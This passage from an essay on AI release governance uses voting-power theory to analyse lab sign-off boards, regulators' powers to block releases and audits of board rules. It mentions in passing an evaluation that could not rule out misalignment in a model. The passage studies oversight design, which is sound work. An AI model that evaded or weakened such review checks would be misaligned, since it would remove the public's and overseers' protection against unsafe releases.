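| Unsafe models released on the planned date | 14% | 44% |
| Safe models that miss the planned date | 37% | 7% |

If the regulator could recall models, it could catch more than half of that 44 per cent after finishing the late reviews. But a recall cannot retrieve a model whose weights anyone can download.

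An OpenAI plan for mandatory testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has the same difficulty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release under this plan, and that developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. CAISI could delay a release but would otherwise be a dummy. The Institute concludes that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

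Whoever has to act usually also has to prove their case. If a release needs approval, the company has to show that the model is safe enough, whereas if the government has to block it, officials have to show that it is too dangerous. METR found the evidence in Anthropic's Risk Report inadequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. On evidence like that, a strict licensing body might refuse a model that a regulator with only an emergency power could not block.

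### How strong is a power to block?

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary only a conditional power to block a model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the Secretary could suspend a model only if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a material risk that the model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That version was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee when LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page recorded it, and Trahan has since revised it.

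A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90. The Secretary can renew a final order only by making a new finding. One order of each kind would therefore stop a model for at most 135 days, after which the release could again go ahead unless the government objected.

The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the model to the Secretary within 72 hours. If it judged that the benefits did not outweigh the risk, but found no imminent catastrophic risk, the emergency power would not apply. The organisation could recommend changes, but the developer could still release the model.

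Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for an order, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the evaluators. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) adds that Commerce would have to show an imminent catastrophic risk. If inaction counts as a yes, the rule for a release is [3; 2, 1, 1], with the weights in the order company, Commerce, court. The company has a veto. Neither Commerce nor the court has a veto alone, because they can stop a release only together.

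A court could also overturn an order under the July FRONTIER Act, so Commerce might need a judge's agreement there too. But if the case took two months, the model would stay off the market during that time under the FRONTIER Act, whereas it would remain available under Anthropic's draft. Hashim also reports an objection from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that, under the draft, the court must consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available.

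Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause, but his plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) would put outside evaluators inside the labs and let the government block risky training, which happens long before a release. The plan also includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The model could not be used for that work during the wait even if officials did nothing, so they would have some time to decide whether to act.

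The European Commission already has a power of this kind. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, it can ask a developer, through its AI Office, to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must notify the Commission about them, but they don't have to wait for its approval before a release. The Commission can halt a model in the EU but has no say over releases elsewhere.

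### One release is enough

A veto inside one company does not stop another company from releasing a model with the same dangerous capability. If five companies could each release such a model, the rule for whether that capability reaches the world is [1; 1, 1, 1, 1, 1], under which every company is a passer and none has a veto.

Suppose all five companies use the four-seat board with a quota of 7, and each member is equally likely to vote yes or no. The safety reviewer at one company then casts the deciding vote on that company's releases with probability 0.625. But that vote affects whether the capability gets out only if the other four companies all refuse, which has probability (11/16)⁴, or about 0.22. The probability that the reviewer decides whether the capability gets out is the product of the two, about 0.14.

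Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the underlying problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, a group of scientists has accidentally created an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish. Each wants to do what is best for the world, but any one of them can publish alone. The decision therefore falls to whoever is most optimistic about publishing, and the most optimistic estimate in a group is likely to be too high.

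Suppose that a release would do harm of size 1, and that each company's estimate of its value has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A single company would mistake the harm for a benefit 16 per cent of the time. With five independent companies, at least one would make this mistake 58 per cent of the time. If all five agreed to release only when their middle estimate was positive, they would make the mistake 3 per cent of the time.

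Bostrom and colleagues similarly recommend that people in this position talk to each other, defer to a shared institution, or otherwise become less willing to act alone. They apply the same advice to a group in which any one member can stop a project, since the most pessimistic member then decides. They also admit that history does not clearly support their advice, because much progress came from people who acted against the views of their contemporaries.

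The model fits AI companies imperfectly. They profit from releases, so they may lean towards release even when they make no error. They also share methods and evidence, so their mistakes are probably correlated, which would make the curse weaker than in the calculation. And a company can learn from a rival's restraint only if it knows the reason. OpenAI publicly explained why it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but another company that releases nothing may have no model ready.

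A single company can do little about the problem by tightening its own rule. In the table, every company has a board of five independent, equally accurate reviewers who each approve 20 per cent of unsafe models, as in the discussion of quotas.

| Rule | Chance that at least one company releases an unsafe model |
|---|---|
| All five companies require three approvals | 25.8% |
| One of them switches to unanimity | 21.3% |
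| All five require four approvals | 3.3% |
| All five require three, and a regulator that refuses 80 per cent of unsafe models must also approve | 5.2% |

Anthropic gives a similar reason for changing its Responsible Scaling Policy. The earlier policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. The current version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful developer would lose its chance to do safety research. Some of Anthropic's commitments apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

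The argument is right about the voting rule, since a refusal changes the outcome only if everyone else also refuses. It is weaker about time, because if a rival is six months behind, one company's refusal delays the capability by six months, which others could use to prepare. And if every company makes the same argument about its rivals, all of them might release models that each would have held back under a rule that bound everyone. Anthropic says the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

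Anthropic would prefer third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. A body that could refuse inadequate arguments would have a veto over the whole industry. With five companies, the rule would be [6; 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1], so a release would need the regulator and any one company. This would be a much stronger outside check than the one in the bill Anthropic circulated.

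### The dispute over a public veto

Jackson calls it "negligent and naive" to leave decisions like the one on GPT-6.1 Astra to any private company. Having the best model on the market is worth a lot of money, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic when they heard of the delay. Even if OpenAI stays careful, its competitors may not. In a letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other organisations asked for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, said "No industry gets to police itself" in a press release from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

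The theory offers some support for this view. A public regulator has more reason than a company to take into account the harm an unsafe model does to outsiders. It is also the only kind of approver discussed here whose refusal can bind every company in a country at once.

That reach also makes a regulator's mistakes more harmful. When five companies decide separately, a safe and useful capability almost always reaches the public, because only one board has to approve it correctly. If a regulator wrongly refuses one safe model in ten, the public can't get the refused capability from any company.

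The review in the June executive order is voluntary, but people still disagreed about how long it should take. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer could share it with other trusted partners. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30. The SAFE AI Act could instead fall behind new releases. Its emergency powers would start almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to come into force, and companies might release several generations of models in that time.

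CGTN (2026) quotes David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, as calling unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America" and arguing that the country must clear away bureaucratic hurdles to win the AI race. A veto that covers every American developer removes the disadvantage of being the only careful one at home, but developers abroad would still be passers. The EU's approach deals with part of this problem because it applies to any model on the EU market, wherever the developer is, but it can't do much about a foreign model that people can download.

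The worry about capture comes in several versions. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would get rules that suit them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI worries instead that, under Anthropic's draft, evaluators who need no licence and are chosen by the companies would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) is meant to limit this by forbidding companies to make an auditor's pay depend on the result, but an auditor who wants to be hired again may still have a reason to please the client.

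A government can also misuse a veto. Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft comes from a company that "a capricious executive branch" has targeted and that now wants protection. If a release needs approval, officials can punish a company they dislike by doing nothing, without giving a reason. If they instead need written findings and a judge's agreement to block a release, this is much harder, but so is stopping a dangerous model when the evidence is incomplete. How much proof to demand from the government therefore depends on which failure seems more likely. For a model that could help someone start an epidemic, the case for requiring approval first is strong, because a court order that arrives two months after the release may be too late. For most other models, a short compulsory wait with a power to block would probably be enough, if the regulator has the staff to finish its reviews in time.

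## How could a lab test and redesign its own board?

A lab can find the veto players, dictators and dummies on its own board with a spreadsheet. Most of the work is rewriting the sign-off rule as yes-or-no conditions. For example, "Leadership decides after consulting the safety team" becomes "leadership says yes", because the outcome doesn't depend on the safety team's answer. The conditions also have to specify whether silence counts as a yes or a no, and whether people are voting to release a model or to halt one. If two people at the company read the policy differently, each reading needs its own spreadsheet, and comparing the two will show which cases the policy leaves open.

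Suppose a release needs a yes from either of two safety leads and from either of two executives. The spreadsheet has one column for each of the four, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and one row for each of the 16 ways they can vote. Ten approvers would need 1,024 rows. A last column applies the rule, which in most spreadsheet programs would be

=AND(OR(A2,B2),OR(C2,D2))

The auditor then makes the same four checks for each approver.

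1. Find the row in which everyone else says yes and this approver says no. If the release fails, the approver has a veto.
2. Find the row in which only this approver says yes. If the release passes, the approver is a passer, and a passer with a veto is a dictator.
3. Pair up the rows that differ only in this approver's vote. With ten approvers there are 512 pairs. Each pair in which the release passes with a yes and fails with a no is a swing, and an approver with no swings is a dummy.
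4. Look for pairs in which the release passes with a no and fails with a yes. There should be none. If there are any, either the formula or the rule itself has a mistake in it.

Under the rule with two safety leads and two executives, nine of the 16 rows pass. No approver has a veto or is a dummy, and each has three swings. For instance, the first safety lead's vote changes the outcome when the second refuses and at least one executive approves. The safety team can therefore block a release only if both leads refuse.

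The method also works for larger boards. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists boards of 7 to 22 members. Twenty-two members can vote in about 4.2 million ways, which is too many for a spreadsheet, but a short program can easily check them all.

### Rules without weights

The rule about safety leads and executives is sensible, but no weights and quota can reproduce it. Call the safety leads A and B and the executives C and D. A and C can release a model together, and so can B and D. If the two pairs swap C and B, the new pairs are A with B and C with D, and neither can release a model. No set of weights allows both original pairs to release a model but neither of the new ones, as in the earlier example of a company where either of two fixed pairs can release a model.

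Taylor and Zwicker proved in 1992 that a rule has weights exactly when no trade of this kind exists. *Weighted and Roughly Weighted Simple Games* (Gvozdeva and Slinko, 2009) describes such a trade as a list of winning coalitions, possibly with repeats, that exchange members until all of them lose. For four approvers, Taylor and Zwicker's theorem guarantees that checking lists of up to 65,536 coalitions is enough, and Gvozdeva and Slinko reduce this limit to 80. For ten approvers, they reduce it from a number with 309 digits to 1.1 million. Most rules without weights, including this one, fail with a trade between two coalitions. Rules with fewer than four approvers always have weights.

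*On the inverse power index problem* (2012) uses a linear program, a standard kind of calculation that either finds suitable weights or shows that none exist, so in practice nobody has to search through trades. Aziz notes that this is quick if the minimal winning coalitions are already listed, although finding whole-number weights can be harder.

The trade between the two pairs is also the simplest kind, a one-for-one swap between two coalitions. *Characterization of threshold functions* (2016) distinguishes the rules that survive every such swap from those that survive every trade. When a rule fails a one-for-one swap, some board members cannot be ranked against each other. If B has already approved, a yes from C completes the release and a yes from A adds nothing. If D has already approved, the reverse is true. The safety lead and the executive have the same number of swings, but neither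 could replace the other.

A company can still describe the rule as two weighted votes that must both pass, one among the safety leads and one among the executives. According to Aziz, every simple game can be written as a set of weighted votes that must all pass, though some games need very many. It seems better to publish the conditions and treat weights as optional shorthand.

### Counting swings without listing every vote

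For a rule that does have weights, there is a shortcut. Write each approver with w votes as 1 + xʷ, where the 1 stands for a no and xʷ for a yes. Multiplying these together for safety's three colleagues on the four-seat board gives

(1 + x³)(1 + x²)(1 + x) = 1 + x + x² + 2x³ + x⁴ + x⁵ + x⁶

The number in front of each power is the number of ways the colleagues' yes votes can add up to that power. For example, they can add up to 3 in two ways, with security alone or with legal and product together. At a quota of 7, safety's vote decides the outcome when the others cast 3, 4, 5 or 6 yes votes, so safety has 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5 swings.

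Mathematicians call such a polynomial a *generating function*. Kakimura and Terai (2025), in *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series*, save time by multiplying out the whole board once and then dividing by 1 + xʷ to remove each approver in turn. Dividing the four-seat board's polynomial by 1 + x removes product and leaves

1 + x² + x³ + x⁴ + x⁵ + x⁶ + x⁷ + x⁹

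Product is a dummy at a quota of 9 because the x⁸ term is missing. With n members and a quota of q, their method computes everybody's Banzhaf index in time proportional to n + q log q, compared with nq for the best earlier method. For the Shapley–Shubik index, they write each approver as 1 + yxʷ, so that the power of y counts how many people have said yes.

*Computing voting power in easy weighted voting games* (2008) recommends generating functions when the weights are "moderate integers". A body of 50 members could vote in more than a quadrillion ways, but if its quota is 200, this method needs only the first 200 coefficients. Its speed doesn't contradict the proof that finding dummies is NP-hard, because the number of coefficients grows with the size of the weights, and in the hard cases the weights are enormous.

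Suppose a junior approver has one vote, and the quota is one more than half of everyone else's votes. The junior's vote matters only if the others can split into two groups with equal votes. If the others have 5, 4, 3 and 2 votes, they can, because 5 + 2 = 4 + 3. If they have 5, 4, 4 and 1, they can't, so the junior is a dummy. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split equally is NP-hard, but it is only difficult when the list is long and the numbers are huge. A release board has few members and small numbers of votes, so the check is easy.

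The same is true when members influence one another. *Social Influence as a Voting System* (2012) proves that finding dummies in such games is coNP-complete, so there is probably no method that is fast in every case. But an auditor who suspects that security copies safety can fill security's column with safety's votes and repeat the checks on the rows that remain.

### Comparing a redesign with the original

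Suppose the company wants to keep the safety reviewer's veto but thinks legal and product have too little influence on the four-seat board. It could give safety two votes and each other member one, with a quota of 4. A release would then need approval from safety and any two of the other three.

The table compares the boards and lists each board's swings in the order safety, security, legal, product. The last two rows are based on the assumptions that reviewers judge independently and that each approves 20 per cent of unsafe models and refuses 10 per cent of safe ones.

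| | Original, [7; 4, 3, 2, 1] | Redesign, [4; 2, 1, 1, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Swings | 5, 3, 1, 1 | 4, 2, 2, 2 |
| Veto players | Safety | Safety |
| Dummies | None | None |
| Who can block a release without safety | Security with legal or product | Any two of the other three |
| Vote patterns that pass | 5 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Unsafe models released | 4.6% | 2.1% |
| Safe models blocked | 11.7% | 12.5% |

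All of these differences come from one row of the spreadsheet. If safety and security approve while legal and product refuse, the original board releases the model and the redesigned board doesn't. The company therefore only has to decide what it wants to happen in that case. On the assumptions in the table, the redesign is better unless β, the earlier measure of how common and damaging unsafe models are, is below about 0.32.

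If security always copies safety's vote, safety becomes a de facto dictator on the original board. The redesign also prevents this, because safety would still need the vote of legal or product. But if all four reviewers judge the same risk estimate and safety is the strictest, the company will gain nothing from the redesign, because both boards will release exactly the same models.

Schuett and colleagues expect most boards to give every member one vote, because the idea is "so commonsensical". A company that dislikes weights could write the redesign as "safety and any two others", which is the same rule without the weights.

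### Absence and recusal

A board that works well with everyone present can behave very differently when a member is ill or has a conflict of interest. On the original four-seat board, the effect of an absence depends on whether the quota stays at 7 or becomes 70 per cent of the votes present.

| Who is absent | Quota stays at 7 | Quota is 70 per cent of the votes present |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Nothing can pass | Security and legal have vetoes; product is a dummy |
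| Security | Safety, legal and product have vetoes | Safety has a veto; nobody is a dummy |
| Legal | Safety and security have vetoes; product is a dummy | The same |
| Product | Safety and security have vetoes; legal is a dummy | The same |

If safety recuses itself, the others have 6 votes. Under a fixed quota, they can't approve a release. Under the percentage rule, they need 4.2 votes, or 5 in practice, so security and legal can release a model without anyone from safety agreeing. A better solution than either is a named deputy who takes over safety's four votes and has the same protection from dismissal.

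Absences among the redesigned board's other members are less of a problem. If security, legal or product is away and the quota stays at 4, each of the three remaining members has a veto, so nobody becomes a dummy.

A percentage rule also gives people a reason to get a reviewer recused. Schuett and colleagues think members must abstain if they have a conflict of interest. Under *Robert's Rules of Order*, the American parliamentary manual, members with a direct personal or financial interest should not vote, but nobody can compel them to abstain (see its *frequently asked questions*). This applies only to interests that other members don't share, so company stock that every reviewer owns would probably not count. If the chief executive can decide who has a conflict, and the quota shrinks when a member is recused, the chief executive can remove safety's veto whenever it is inconvenient.

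### What an abstention does

An abstention can help block a release or have no effect, depending on how the company counts votes. Under Robert's Rules of Order, an abstention has no effect if approval requires a share of the votes cast, but it works like a no if approval requires a share of the members present or of the whole membership.

On the four-seat board with a 70 per cent rule, a safety reviewer who abstains but stays in the room still blocks every release if the company calculates the 70 per cent from the votes held by everyone present. If the reviewer leaves, security and legal can approve the release. If the company counts only votes cast, an abstaining reviewer has the same effect whether they stay or leave.

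These details can greatly reduce the number of approvals a release needs. Schuett and colleagues describe a ten-member board, where a majority of all members is six but a majority of seven members present is only four. Suppose the board has a *quorum*, or minimum attendance, of six and decides by a majority of votes cast. If six members attend and three abstain, two yes votes are enough for a release.

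A quorum rule can even make an opponent's attendance help the other side. Suppose five of the ten members want to release a model, and only one opponent is free to attend. The five are too few for a quorum, so they can't approve the release on their own. If the opponent comes to vote no, the board has a quorum and approves the release by five votes to one.

The usual theory leaves all of this out because it counts everything except a yes as a no. Felsenthal and Machover (2002) point out in *Models and reality* that researchers had even misdescribed real rules, including the UN Security Council's, to fit that assumption. An auditor could easily make the same mistake with a company's policy. Machover and Felsenthal (1997) had already proposed a model with abstention as a third option in *Ternary Voting Games*. With ten approvers, it has 59,049 vote patterns instead of 1,024, still few for a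 computer.

Measuring power in this model also requires a probability of abstaining. Machover and Felsenthal gave each of the three options a probability of one third. In *Response to Braham and Steffen*, Machover concedes that this figure has no good conceptual basis and seems unrealistically high. Braham and Steffen proposed treating abstainers as absent and using a separate yes-or-no game for each possible set of voters. Their model suits recusal better, and the table of absences is based on it.

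Machover also quotes Jeremy Bentham, who thought members should have to attend but be free to declare themselves undecided. He thought a large number of undecided votes showed that the assembly's deliberations "had not yet reached maturity". If a safety reviewer on a release board can't tell whether a model is safe, that is a good reason to wait, so the rule should count the reviewer's undecided vote as a refusal for now.

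### Adding, removing and splitting seats

Adding a reviewer can take away somebody else's veto. Suppose the four-seat board gains an outside auditor with one vote, and the quota stays at 7. Security, legal, product and the auditor together now have exactly 7 votes, so they can release a model over safety's objection. Raising the quota to 8 restores safety's veto and leaves no dummies.

Removing a seat can do as much damage. If the company abolishes the product seat and keeps the quota at 7, safety and security can still release a model together, but safety and legal have only 6 votes between them. Security gains a veto and legal becomes a dummy, although neither seat's weight has changed.

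In principle, somebody could weaken a particular reviewer by choosing which other seats to remove. Kaczmarek and Rothe (2025), in *Control by Deleting Players from Weighted Voting Games Is NP^PP-Complete*, give the example [8; 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1], where a member with 2 votes has a Banzhaf measure of 1/4. Removing a member with 3 votes lowers it to 3/16, while removing another member with 2 votes leaves it at 1/4. They prove that deciding whether removing up to a given number of members would lower a member's power is among the hardest problems in the class NP^PP. Such problems combine a search with a count, in this case a search over which seats to remove and a count of the swings for each choice. *Control by Adding Players to Change or Maintain the Shapley-Shubik* (2024) has the equivalent result for adding members.

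Kaczmarek and Rothe see this difficulty as practical protection against manipulation, since the software that can often solve NP-hard problems can't handle these. But it won't protect a reviewer on a ten-seat board, because each of the nine colleagues can vote yes, vote no or lose their seat, which makes only 19,683 cases to check.

Splitting a seat in two can raise or lower a member's share of power. Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014), in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*, start with three members who have 2 votes each, and split one of them into two members with 1 vote each. Before the split, each member has a third of the Banzhaf power at a quota of 4, 5 or 6. After it, the two halves together have a third at a quota of 4, a quarter at 5 and a half at 6. Splitting a seat in two can at most double its share, and finding out whether any split would help is NP-hard in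 general. When several large members split their seats, their combined Shapley–Shubik power can't exceed twice their share of the votes, according to *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021), although no such limit exists for the Banzhaf share.

These results matter most when members divide a prize according to their power. For release decisions, a step in the proof by Aziz and colleagues is more informative. It shows that the two halves of a split seat always have twice as many swings in total as the original seat. The extra seat also doubles the number of ways the others can vote, so the Banzhaf measures of the two halves always add up to the original seat's, and someone who controls both halves gains nothing.

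The outcome is different if two people fill the new seats. Suppose the company replaces its safety reviewer with two co-leads who have two votes each, and keeps the quota at 7. If only one of them objects, the rest of the board has 8 votes and can approve the release, so the safety team has a veto only when both co-leads object. Merging seats carries the opposite risk. If safety takes over security's 3 votes, it has 7 and becomes a dictator.

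### What the spreadsheet leaves out

A board can pass all of these checks and still have no effect on releases. Axon, which makes tasers and police equipment, had an eleven-member ethics board. In 2022 the company announced, without first consulting the board, that it planned to develop taser-equipped drones for schools, and nine members resigned. Schuett and colleagues count this among several failures of ethics boards. They also mention Google's external AI council, which closed a week after it was announced because of protests over some members.

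To find out whether its reviewers make a difference, a company needs to record each reviewer's judgement before the meeting, their final vote and their reason for any change. It should also record the safeguards that the product team added along the way, and the name of anyone who decided that a model didn't need a review. Ordinary minutes aren't enough, because under Robert's Rules of Order they should record what the members did and leave out what they said. Years of detailed records may still leave a reviewer's influence uncertain, but without them the company would have almost no evidence of it.

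Reviewers also need some evidence that doesn't come from the people who want the release. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company might, intentionally or not, withhold or misrepresent information, deliver it late, or bury it in long documents. They expect internal auditors and outside assurance providers to be the most objective sources, and advise boards to cross-check several sources. Adding another board may also lead other teams to assess risks less thoroughly, because they think the board will do it.

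They propose that a company should be able to remove a board member only with a special majority and for a special reason, such as breaking the board's code of conduct, and never for a decision on the substance of a case. They also think a board is more independent if it chooses its own new members and doesn't depend on the company for each year's money. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram, is funded through a trust that Meta pays several years in advance.

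In 2023 that was the only ethics board they knew of whose decisions were binding. An outside board can get this power through a contract, but the worst legal consequence of breaking the contract is having to pay. If the penalty is small compared with the revenue from a new model, the company may ignore the veto. An internal board can hardly have binding powers, in their view, and its members have less protection if they argue against a release, but it can more easily find out what is going on.

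Finally, the written rule should specify what happens when approvers disagree and who can overrule them. If two executives must both sign, it is enough to write that the model stays unreleased when they disagree. An override by the company's directors needs its own column in the spreadsheet. If the directors can release any model that the four-seat board refuses, safety loses its veto and its Banzhaf measure falls from 0.625 to 0.3125, compared with 0.6875 for the directors. Schuett and colleagues mention a narrower option, under which the directors can override a decision only with the same voting majority as the ethics board had. A refusal by six votes to five would then be easy to overturn, but a unanimous refusal would stand unless every director voted to release the model.
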